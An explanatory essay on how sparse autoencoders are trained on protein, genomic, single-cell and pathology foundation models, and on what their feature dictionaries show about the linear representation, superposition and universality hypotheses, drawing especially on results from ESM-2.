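# Do sparse dictionaries of protein, genomic and pathology models support the linear representation hypothesis?

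## What are these models, and what does a sparse dictionary do to them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network into pieces a person can recognise. The method came into wide use on language models in 2023, and since late 2024 researchers have also applied it to foundation models of proteins, DNA, gene activity and tissue images. A foundation model is a large network trained on unlabelled data, usually to predict hidden or next parts of it, and then reused for many tasks. The resulting "dictionaries" bear on three hypotheses developed in work on language models: that a model stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), that a feature is a direction (the linear representation hypothesis), and that separately trained models learn the same features (universality). How much we can learn about any of these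 from the dictionaries depends on what goes into each model and what an SAE can return.

### The models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. ESM-2, a family of models from Meta, and its successor ESMC treat this string as text. Training hides some of the letters, and the model predicts them from the rest. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, the page that introduces ESMC, compares the task to filling the gaps in "To __ or not to __"; a protein version begins MSK_EEL_TG. The training data doesn't include protein structures or functions, so anything the model learns about them comes from statistical patterns in the sequences. Those patterns carry this information because evolution mostly keeps mutations that leave a protein working. Both families represent each residue (one amino acid in its place in the chain) as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The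 models range from the smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, six layers and vectors of 320 numbers, to the largest ESMC, with 6 billion parameters, 80 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

Models that predict three-dimensional structure fit this scheme less well. Boltz-2, for example, also holds a vector for every pair of residues, so a protein of 500 residues has 250,000 pair vectors. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) had to compress these vectors into a summary for each residue before they could apply an SAE.

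Evo 2 takes in DNA and predicts the next base. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained the larger of its two versions on 9.3 trillion bases from every domain of life. Most of its layers are convolutions, which mix each position with others over short, medium or long stretches, with attention layers interspersed among them, in which each position draws on others according to their content. Because the model works from left to right, each base's vector can depend only on that base and the ones before it, whereas a vector in ESM-2 draws on both sides of the chain. Each base gets its own vector, which has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. Nucleotide Transformer, another DNA model, cuts the sequence into chunks of six bases, as *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints*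 describes, so a dictionary trained on it could not locate a feature more precisely than one chunk.

Geneformer and scGPT start from measurements of how active each gene is in a single cell. These measurements have no natural order, so each model needs a way to turn a cell into something like a sentence. Geneformer ranks the cell's genes by activity, hides some entries and predicts which genes belong there. scGPT pairs each gene with a coarse activity level, hides some of the levels and predicts them. In both models, each vector represents a gene as it appears in one cell. Averaging the gene vectors, or adding a special token, gives a vector for the whole cell.

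Pathology models work on scanned slides of tissue, which are so large that software first cuts them into tiles. PLUTO and UNI2-h are vision transformers trained without labels. Much of that training consists of showing the network altered views of the same image and adjusting it until the outputs match. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) used UNI2-h to convert tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, about 128 micrometres on a side, into vectors of 1,536 numbers each. A tile is a coarser unit than an amino acid, because a single vector has to describe everything in it, which can include dozens of cells of several kinds and whatever lies between them.

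### Layers, activations and neurons

Each layer of these networks computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of input. An activation of 320 numbers is a point in a 320-dimensional space, and "direction" here means a direction in that space.

In a transformer, each layer contains an attention step and a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, so the stream after layer four contains the summed outputs of the layers up to that point. Evo 2 also has a residual stream, although it uses convolutions. An SAE can be trained on either the stream or the output of a single component, and the choice affects what its features describe. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* offers both kinds for every layer of ESMC, with dictionaries of MLP outputs for studying what one layer computes and dictionaries of the stream for a more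 global picture. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the stream of ESM-2 in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, and Brixi and colleagues used the stream of Evo 2.

This literature uses "neuron" inconsistently. Strictly, the word means one hidden unit inside a layer, but *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) uses it for each of the 320 coordinates of the residual stream, which it compares with its SAE features. A hidden unit passes through a nonlinear function, which makes training somewhat more likely to align a feature with it. This effect is much weaker for residual stream coordinates, so finding coordinates that match no single concept is less surprising.

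### From activation to code and back

An SAE handles one activation x at a time. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a bias b and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

The result z is the code. It has one number for each feature in the dictionary, and none of the numbers is negative. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction d by its number in the code and adds everything up, along with a constant offset c:

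x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offsets together, over millions of activations, to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared error measures how far the sum of directions is from the original activation. The L1 penalty is the total activity of the code multiplied by a weight λ, which the researcher sets. Without some constraint of this kind, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild x in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that, unless the length of the directions is also controlled, the SAE could lengthen them and shrink its codes, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Training uses no labels at any stage.

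A two-dimensional example is enough to show the penalty's effect. The dictionary in this example has no offset and four directions of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₄ = (−0.8, 0.6).

| Activation | Code (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4, 0, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 |
| (3, 4) | (0, 0, 5, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 |
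| (4, 4) | (0, 0, 5.6, 0) | (3.36, 4.48) | 0.64 | 5.6 |
| (4, 4) | (1, 0, 5, 0) | (4, 4) | 0 | 6 |

Both codes for (3, 4) reconstruct it exactly, but the one that uses d₃ alone has a lower loss, so training favours it. The activation (4, 4) lies along none of the four directions, but one direction approximates it closely and two together reconstruct it exactly. At λ = 1, the two-feature code has the lower loss, 6 against 6.24. At λ = 4, the single-feature code does, 23.04 against 24. The number of features an activation "contains" therefore depends partly on λ.

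The penalty also causes shrinkage, where the right feature fires but too weakly. With λ = 1, the best code for (3, 4) puts 4.5 on d₃ instead of 5, because the error rises to 0.25 but the penalty falls by 0.5, which lowers the total from 5 to 4.75. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest numbers in each code. Biohub's ESMC dictionaries use TopK, with k ranging from 16 to 512. But a fixed k doesn't suit every input. With k = 1, the toy dictionary rebuilds (3, 4) exactly but not (4, 4).

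BatchTopK keeps the kB largest values across a batch of B activations, rather than the k largest in each activation, so a complicated stretch of sequence can use more features than a monotonous one. Brixi and colleagues trained their Evo 2 dictionary with k = 64 and batches of 16,384, which allows about a million nonzero values per batch. Outside training, there may be no batch to compare against, in which case the SAE uses a fixed threshold estimated beforehand.

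An SAE's decoder can only add up directions, whichever rule sets the sparsity. If a model represented some property along a circle, the SAE would still return directions, perhaps several that each cover part of the circle. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the model's features are linear.

### How large to make the dictionary

The expansion factor is the ratio of features to dimensions. Simon and Zou expanded the 320 dimensions of the smallest ESM-2 into 10,240 features, a factor of 32. The expansion helps separate features that share neurons. In a model with 480 neurons, each neuron responds to several features at once, and spreading the same information over about 20,000 nodes means each feature can have its own node, according to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*.

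| Model | One activation stands for | Dimensions | Features | Expansion factor | Sparsity rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8M | an amino acid | 320 | 10,240 | 32 | L1 | Simon and Zou |
| ESMC, 6B | an amino acid | 2,560 | 16,384 | 6.4 | TopK, k = 64 | Biohub |
| Evo 2, 7B | a DNA base | 4,096 | 32,768 | 8 | BatchTopK, k = 64 | Brixi and colleagues |
| UNI2-h | an image tile | 1,536 | 12,288 | 8 | L1 | Qin and colleagues |

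The researcher picks the number of features in a dictionary before training starts. For a single layer of the largest ESMC model, Biohub offers dictionaries with 8,192 to 131,072 features, or 3.2 to 51 times the layer's width. So a dictionary with more features than the layer has dimensions does not by itself show that the model stores that many features.

Some dictionary entries may never be used. In the toy example d₄ never fires, and it would be a dead feature if it never fired on any other input either. Brixi and colleagues call a feature dead after 10 million training inputs without firing. Dead features waste capacity, and they cannot recover on their own, because a feature that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction and so gets no correction. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead features to predict the error left by the live ones. *G4SAINT enables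 interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins*, which uses the same design on ESM-2, gives this term a small weight of 1/128.

Dictionary size also changes what the live features represent. In Biohub's example, a small ESMC dictionary might have a single feature for all kinds of metal-binding site, while a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. This is called feature splitting. In a related problem, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call absorption, a specialised feature also takes over the general property. The general metal-binding feature might then not activate on zinc fingers, where a biologist would expect it to, even though the model still encodes the information.

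Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a nested "Matryoshka" SAE on activations from the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. The SAE learns to reconstruct each activation from a small first block of features alone, then from a larger block that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size, which encourages the first block to learn broad features and later blocks to learn details.

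### Why biology

Sparse coding is older than today's language models. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies, cite sparse sentence embeddings from 2018 as a precedent. In 2023 two groups, one at Anthropic, showed that SAEs could extract readable features from transformer language models, and by 2024 Anthropic had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that a feature can have a convincing description, or be useful for steering a model, without explaining how the model computes its answer.

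One difficulty with language models is that there is no independent record of what a feature means, so whether it represents sarcasm depends on someone's reading of the sentences on which it fires. Simon and Zou note that features of models trained on chess and Othello can be compared with the state of the board, and they argue that proteins offer a similar check. They scored their features against 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database, which records binding sites, domains and motifs down to the residue. For DNA, Brixi and colleagues could use existing annotations of genes, exons and introns. Researchers also hope to learn some biology from the features, which Adams and colleagues call "studying the model to study the biology". A feature that fires consistently on something no database lists might represent a motif that nobody has described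 yet.

Annotation databases have gaps, so a feature that matches nothing in them could be noise or a discovery, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. The scores can also influence which dictionary is chosen. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot, though they computed their final scores on proteins held back from that choice. The check is even looser in pathology. Qin and colleagues had no concept labels for their 141 million training tiles. They represent each feature by the ten tiles on which it fires most strongly, and a person has to identify what those tiles have in common.

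## What do the three hypotheses claim, and what would count against them?

Researchers use each of the three names for several claims, some much stronger than others. The linear representation hypothesis spread through *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), usually as the bare statement that features are directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted five papers that had used the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The largest group in its classification assumes the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear method such as a sparse autoencoder.

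### Linear representation

The claim that a model represents a concept linearly may mean only that one can read the concept off along a direction in the model's activations. Let x be the activation for one amino acid (a residue) in a protein, and consider a yes-or-no concept such as whether that residue binds zinc. The reading claim holds if some linear probe, a list of weights b, makes the dot product b·x (multiply matching numbers, then add) high for zinc-binding residues and low for the rest. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) call this the measurement sense of the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

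A failed probe would count against the reading claim, though the failure may only reflect a poor choice of concept. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on Othello games. Probes for black or white stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%. A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. It may also detect something other than the intended concept. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe could pick up that association along with the concept it was meant to find.

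The intervention claim holds if adding a multiple of some direction to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves unrelated concepts alone, for instance by turning English output into French without changing whether the text is about a man or a woman. Park and colleagues proved that reading and intervention are connected, but only at the last layer of a language model, where a dot product between the activation and a vector for each word gives the next-word probabilities. The reading and intervention directions generally differ there, but they coincide under a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues dispute how much this shows, because the right angles appear even where they should not.

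No such proof exists for earlier layers, so only an experiment can show whether a readable direction also steers the model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried steering Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and found it less reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples separated poorly along the steering direction.

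A more ambitious claim is that the whole activation is a sum of a few feature directions a₁, a₂, …, each multiplied by its strength z₁, z₂, …, just as an SAE's decoder reconstructs it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation. They distinguish it from linear accessibility, which means that the activation's dot product with some probe vector recovers each z.

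A feature's probe vector can differ in direction from the feature's vector in the sum. Suppose a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with strengths 3 and 5. The activation is then (6, 4), and its dot product with a₁ is 6, twice the true strength, because a₂ points partly the same way as a₁. The probe b₁ = (1, −0.75) is at right angles to a₂ and gives exactly 3. In an SAE, the decoder holds the a's and the encoder holds the b's, so it makes little sense to ask which is the "true" direction.

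Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a rule for measuring. They are easy to confuse because both are lists of the same length. But if we change the units of one coordinate so that its values double, the steering vector's entry also doubles, while the probe's entry has to halve to give the same reading. Another claim in the family allows a feature to fill a plane or a larger subspace. Such a feature is still linear, although no single direction captures it. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't automatically support the others.

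### Some features or all of them

Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a network represents some of its features as directions, from a strong form, in which it represents all of them that way. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative, but later wished the post had been more confident that the strong form is wrong.

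Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a curved feature wasn't one of the "some" features it covers. A single counterexample would refute the strong form. Their survey lists several from language models, including circles for the days of the week, but even these are open to dispute. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), ordered circles can also arise when a network compresses features that are themselves one-dimensional. In the comments on the original post, Smith said that a mechanism that is difficult to express in terms of directions would be counterevidence, but that a vaguer definition of "feature" could probably rescue the hypothesis.

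Lee and colleagues' remedy is to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and to state whether the claim is that the model contains the information or that it uses it. Protein models suit this well because Swiss-Prot supplies the labels. For example, the claim that layer 4 of the smallest ESM-2 encodes zinc fingers along one direction, on Swiss-Prot sequences, could turn out false. But no number of such claims would establish the strong form, since the features that people have named may be the ones that are easiest to find along a line. If the claim is about "nearly all" features, nobody can calculate the share either, because nobody has a complete list of a model's features.

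### Superposition

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, but testing for it requires a stricter definition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated type can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Without the second condition, the definition would include features that no decoder could recover.

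A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions have a typical overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of about 1/√d, or 0.02 in the 2,560 dimensions of the largest ESMC. A standard argument used by Garg and colleagues guarantees room for about e^(dμ²/4) directions with no two overlapping by more than μ. For d = 2,560 and μ = 0.2, that is over 100 billion. The smallest ESM-2 has only 320 dimensions, so the same argument guarantees room for 10,240 directions, the size of Simon and Zou's dictionary, only if overlaps of up to 0.34 are allowed.

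When feature directions overlap, reading one feature along its own direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. If k other features are active at strength 1 in random directions in a d-dimensional space, their contributions partly cancel and leave an error of around √(k/d). With 64 active features in 2,560 dimensions, the error is about 0.16, which is small enough to tell a present feature from an absent one. With 640, it is 0.5. So superposition works only if each feature is rarely active, however many features there are in total.

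How rare the features must be depends on the decoder. Two features can share a single dimension, with one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. If they are seldom active together, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly by treating positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. But Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become.

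Garg and colleagues considered the general case of m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. An elaborate nonlinear decoder needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). A linear decoder needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k), and k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width needed in the nonlinear case but nearly quadruples it in the linear case. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear decoder makes little difference to these requirements. An SAE's encoder is a linear map with a bias and a ReLU, so a model could in principle store features that an SAE cannot read out cleanly.

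Neurons that respond to several concepts do not establish superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45° to the two neurons that carry them, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Superposition also doesn't require one-dimensional features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) restates it for features that each take up a small subspace. A model could therefore have superposition even if its activations were not sparse sums of single directions.

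### Universality

Tests of universality fall into three levels, depending on what one compares.

At the lowest level, researchers train two SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. This tests the training method more than the model. If the two dictionaries disagree, at least one contains directions that are not units of the model, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Agreement would show that SAE training is reproducible, but the directions it finds still might not be the model's own units.

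Comparing different models of the same kind of data, such as ESM-2 and ESMC, tests the hypothesis more directly. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish translation, where one model's activations can be converted into the other's through their dictionaries, from concept consistency, where the features themselves match one to one. In their experiments, training for either one did not reliably produce the other. Only concept consistency amounts to universality of features, since two models could hold the same information but divide it into different features.

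The choice of similarity measure also matters. Yao and colleagues repeat a known warning that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear change to the activations cannot distinguish models when the sample contains no more inputs than the models have dimensions. By such a measure, two pathology models with 1,536-dimensional vectors would generally look identical on a sample of 1,000 tiles.

Models from different domains cannot share the same features, because a zinc finger has no counterpart in an image of tissue. They can only organise their features in the same way, for example as sparse sums of directions, with more features than dimensions and broad features that contain narrower ones. Results from proteins, DNA and tissue are relevant to language models at this level. Using the same method in each domain also undermines the comparison most at this level, because researchers who apply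 SAEs in every domain will find sparse sums of directions in every domain.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Suppose a model represented the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1, with all dates equally common. We give an SAE 32 evenly spaced directions and let it use one at a time. Neighbouring directions are 11.25° apart, so every point lies within 5.625° of one of them. For a point at an angle θ from its nearest direction, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. Averaging over all the points, with a = π/32 (5.625° in radians), gives

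mean squared error = ½ − sin(2a)/(4a) ≈ a²/3 ≈ 0.003

The variance of the points is 1, so the dictionary explains 99.7% of it. Eight directions would explain 95%, and 64 would explain 99.9%. Yet no direction is a natural unit of this model, because turning the whole dictionary by 3° gives a different set that fits equally well.

The circle also passes other common checks. Each feature fires on a stretch of about 11 days, so a person could label one of them "early March". There are 32 features in two dimensions, which looks like superposition. If a second dictionary is rotated by any angle, each direction in the first still has a match in the second with a cosine above 0.995, which looks like universality. Two details reveal the circle. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.98, so they are far from right angles. And when a feature fires, its strength stays between 0.995 and 1, so the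 strength carries almost no information about the date, whereas under the hypothesis the amount along a direction measures the feature.

Interpretable features are weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions a model uses. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An SAE can also return the wrong directions even when the model is linear. Smith imagines a model with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large dictionary could learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and rebuild every activation with one active feature where the model used two directions.

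Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, looked for testable consequences of the sparse sum. They showed that if the sum holds exactly, no other dictionary can rebuild every activation with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active features. The proof assumes that feature strengths vary freely, so it doesn't cover Smith's example if each colour is simply present or absent. A second theorem implies that dictionaries too small to hold every feature should, with a suitable sparsity setting, recover the most common true features first and add rarer ones as they grow.

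Three predictions follow, and Peng and colleagues tested them on two text-embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. First, features of small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. Second, dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. They shared 26 to 59% of their directions, while principal components (the directions of greatest variance) shared at most 15%. Third, large dictionaries should recover both broad features and the narrower ones within them. On three hierarchies with known labels, recovery at every level was best with the two largest dictionary sizes.

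These predictions are better tests than reconstruction because any of them could have failed. But matching features by direction would not detect the circle, because directions on the circle always have close matches. Matching features by when they fire is a stricter test. On the circle, each feature of a dictionary four times as large covers a quarter as many days, so its firing correlates with the original feature's at no more than about 0.5. Peng and colleagues also matched features by firing, with a threshold of 0.7, and 60% of features in one model and 66% in the other still persisted. That would be hard to explain if each larger dictionary only divided the same curves more finely.

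| Claim | A result that would support it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: a direction carries the concept | A linear probe recovers the concept on new inputs and beats a probe on shuffled labels | Linear probes fail where a nonlinear probe succeeds |
| Intervention: adding the direction changes the output | The output changes in proportion and unrelated properties stay the same | The output doesn't change, changes erratically, or changes as much for random directions |
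| Sparse sum of one-dimensional features | Features persist across dictionary sizes, both in direction and in when they fire | Larger dictionaries keep cutting the same curve into shorter pieces |
| Weak form: some features are directions | One feature that passes the reading and intervention tests | No single result |
| Strong form: all or nearly all features are directions | Searches for curved features, with methods able to find them, turn up few or none | A feature that the model uses and that no single direction captures |
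| Superposition | More distinct, readable features than dimensions, with small overlaps between most pairs | The surplus features are duplicates or neighbouring pieces of one curve |
| Universality across SAE seeds | Most features match one to one, in direction and in firing | Many features appear in only one of the dictionaries |
| Universality across models of the same data | Features match one to one on many more inputs than the models have dimensions | Activations translate between the models but features don't match |
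| Universality of form across domains | Methods that could find curves find mostly straight features in each domain | Features are mostly straight in one domain and mostly curved in another, or untrained networks give the same picture |

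## What have dictionaries found in protein models?

Protein models give the most direct test of the reading claim, because Swiss-Prot records what individual residues do. In an L1-trained SAE like Simon and Zou's, each feature is a linear readout followed by a cut-off. A feature that fires on nearly every zinc finger in new proteins, and on little else, is in effect a successful linear probe that training found without labels. Since 2024 researchers have found features of this kind for a few hundred concepts. Most features in the same dictionaries match no concept, though, and both counts depend heavily on how researchers score a match.

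### Scoring a feature against Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou trained dictionaries for all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, using 5 million protein sequences. To score the features, they drew 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot and split them into a validation half and a test half. They kept the 433 concepts that, in the validation half, had more than 10 separate occurrences or covered more than 1,500 amino acids. They scaled each feature from 0 to 1, turned it into a yes-or-no prediction at five cut-offs, and kept the cut-off with the best F1 score.

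F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's firings that land on the concept, with recall, the share of the concept that the feature catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The usual F1 score, calculated by residue, works badly here because features are often much narrower than annotations. One of Simon and Zou's features fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. All its firings in the test set fall inside tyrosine recombinase domains, so its precision is 1.0. But each domain is hundreds of residues long, so two hits per domain give a recall of only 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere inside it. This feature fires in every tyrosine recombinase domain they tested, so its adjusted recall and F1 are both 1.0.

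The adjustment makes sense, but it also makes the score lenient. A feature has a recall of 1 if it fires on even a single residue in every copy of a domain. It then needs a precision of just over one third to pass the threshold of 0.5 and be labelled with the whole domain, so nearly two thirds of its firings could fall outside that domain.

The best layer had 2,548 matches, and up to 143 of the 433 concepts had at least one. Single neurons did far worse, and the matches disappeared when Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights. The 2,548 matches may include some features more than once, because the methods section describes counting pairs of a feature and a concept. That many distinct features would be 25% of the 10,240 in the dictionary, but the same preprint reports that fewer than 20% have a Swiss-Prot label. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, reports 2,309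 features. On any of these counts, at least three quarters of the dictionary's features match no concept on the list.

Many matches also share the same concept. The 2,548 matches cover at most 143 concepts, an average of at least 17 per concept. In one group of features with similar directions, Simon and Zou found three that fire within the binding site of kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules), each on a slightly different part of it. In another group, all three features are labeled "TBDR beta barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in the outer membrane of some bacteria. The label fits one of them well, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two fire on many kinds of beta barrel, but their F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611 still pass the threshold, so they get a label that is too narrow.

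### Descriptions written by a language model

Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe features that Swiss-Prot could not label. They picked 1,200 features at random and, for each one, gave Claude the database records of about 40 proteins and how strongly the feature activated on each. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's peak activation in new proteins from their records. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot barely correlated with how well its description worked (0.11), so the method seems to do nearly as well on features with no label.

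This test could have failed, so it is more informative than a plausible description alone. But Claude only had to predict how strongly a feature fires in a protein, not where. The records also included the protein's name and family, so a description that got only the family right could score well. Two of the examples suggest this. The description of a feature for the Nudix box, a short motif that marks one family of enzymes, reached a correlation of 0.98. The description of a feature for a type of helix found in many unrelated proteins did worse, and Simon and Zou suggest that this diversity made the feature harder to predict. The test also excluded features with too few strongly activating proteins, so it provides little evidence about the rarest ones.

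### Gaps in the database

Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. All but one of the proteins on which the Nudix feature fired strongly had a Nudix label, and InterPro, a database of protein families and domains, listed a Nudix motif for the exception. A feature for peptidase S1, a domain found in many protein-cutting enzymes, also identified a protein whose domain was missing from Swiss-Prot but recorded in InterPro. Simon and Zou used another feature to propose unannotated binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes that transfer sugars, but they note that these sites still need validation.

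The two confirmed cases show that the features track something real, but they are not discoveries, because another database already had the answer. A public review on PREreview also objected that a biologist would normally use a standard tool such as BLAST to find similar sequences and copy their annotations, which would probably have worked here. The feature would add something if it found a motif that sequence search misses.

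### Features for protein families

A protein family is a group of proteins with a common ancestor, and its members usually have similar sequences. Adams and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on a larger ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. They called a feature family-specific if its activations predicted membership in some family with an F1 above 0.7. For this test, they clustered the Swiss-Prot proteins at 30% sequence identity, which limits how much near-copies can raise a feature's score.

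Many features passed. One fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that let bacteria resist penicillin, and barely responds to similar structures in other proteins. Others are generic, such as one that fires on disordered regions (stretches with no fixed shape) across many protein families. Even the generic features can be surprisingly specific. For example, there are several features for alpha helices rather than one, including one for the beginning of a helix and one for helices buried inside the protein.

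The balance between the two kinds of feature depends on the SAE's settings. A smaller k or a larger dictionary gave more family-specific features. Adams and colleagues suggest that family identity may be the most salient signal for reconstruction, so the SAE still captures it when few features can be active. Another possibility is that ESM-2 has separate directions for "helix" and "beta-lactamase", and the SAE merges them to use one active feature instead of two. This would be Smith's colour-and-shape problem in a protein model. Both explanations predict more family-specific features when fewer features can be active, so counting those features can't distinguish between them.

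Gujral, Bafna and colleagues published a similar study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to MIT, where they work, their features most often encoded protein family and certain functions. The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* reports that they used Claude to add annotations such as a protein's name, family and related pathways. Because these annotations included family, it is not very surprising that many features were labeled with it. They also trained transcoders, a variant of the SAE that tracks how information changes inside the model.

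Adams and colleagues also interpreted features by training linear probes on them to predict protein properties, then looking at which features had the largest weights. This method relies less on matching features to labels one at a time. The probes did about as well as probes on ESM-2's own activations, so the dictionary had kept most of the relevant information. For proteins that end up in the cell nucleus, the top features fired on nuclear localization signals, the short sequences that direct a protein there. One of these features fired on both ends of a two-part signal even though the distance between them varies.

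In other cases the probe succeeded by using a much simpler correlation. In layer 4, the top feature for predicting helices detected proline, an amino acid that often sits at helix boundaries. Predictions of the temperature at which a protein unfolds relied mostly on features for single amino acids, such as glutamine, whose absence is associated with greater stability. We might have concluded from the probes' accuracy alone that ESM-2 has a direction for "helix" in layer 4 or for "heat-stable". A few predictive features had no obvious explanation, including one that predicts membrane proteins but fires mainly on runs of alanine.

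### Larger models match more concepts

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang compared the smallest ESM-2 with the 3-billion-parameter version. They used Simon and Zou's scoring on 476 concepts and about 31 million amino acids, and gave both models dictionaries of 20,480 features with 100 active at a time. The larger model had a matching feature for 233 concepts, or 49%, with either a TopK or a Matryoshka dictionary. The smaller model had matches for 95 concepts with TopK and 72 with Matryoshka. The larger model's best feature also scored higher than the smaller model's on over 400 of the concepts, by 0.25 on average.

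| Type of concept | Concepts tested | Matched in the 8M model (TopK) | Matched in the 3B model (TopK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 72 | 195 |
| Regions | 55 | 13 | 20 |
| Short motifs | 37 | 3 | 5 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Targeting peptides | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| All types, including those not listed | 476 | 95 | 233 |

Domains account for 123 of the 138 extra concepts that the larger model matched. Of the 220 other concepts, the larger model matched 38 and the smaller one 23. Recognizing protein families also helps most with domains, because proteins that share a domain are often related and one correct residue per domain is enough for full recall. So we can't tell from these scores whether the larger model learned many more kinds of protein part or became better at telling families apart.

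The comparison is also not entirely fair because the dictionaries are the same size but the models have different widths. The smaller model has 320 dimensions, so 20,480 features is an expansion of 64, and 100 active features is nearly a third of its width. For the larger model, the expansion is 8 and the active features are about 4% of the width. A loose sparsity limit does less to push an SAE towards meaningful directions. Simon and Zou's L1 dictionaries for the same small model matched up to 143 of 433 concepts (33%), although their list of concepts was different. The true gap between the models is probably smaller than the gap between 233 and 72 or 95.

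I would still expect a gap to remain. <br>

The revised version of Simon and Zou's paper, which later appeared in *Nature Methods*, adds the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and reports that this model captures substantially more concepts than the smallest one. Neither comparison shows whether the small model lacks the missing concepts or stores them in a form that the SAE fails to isolate. Linear probes trained with labels on both models would help distinguish these possibilities.

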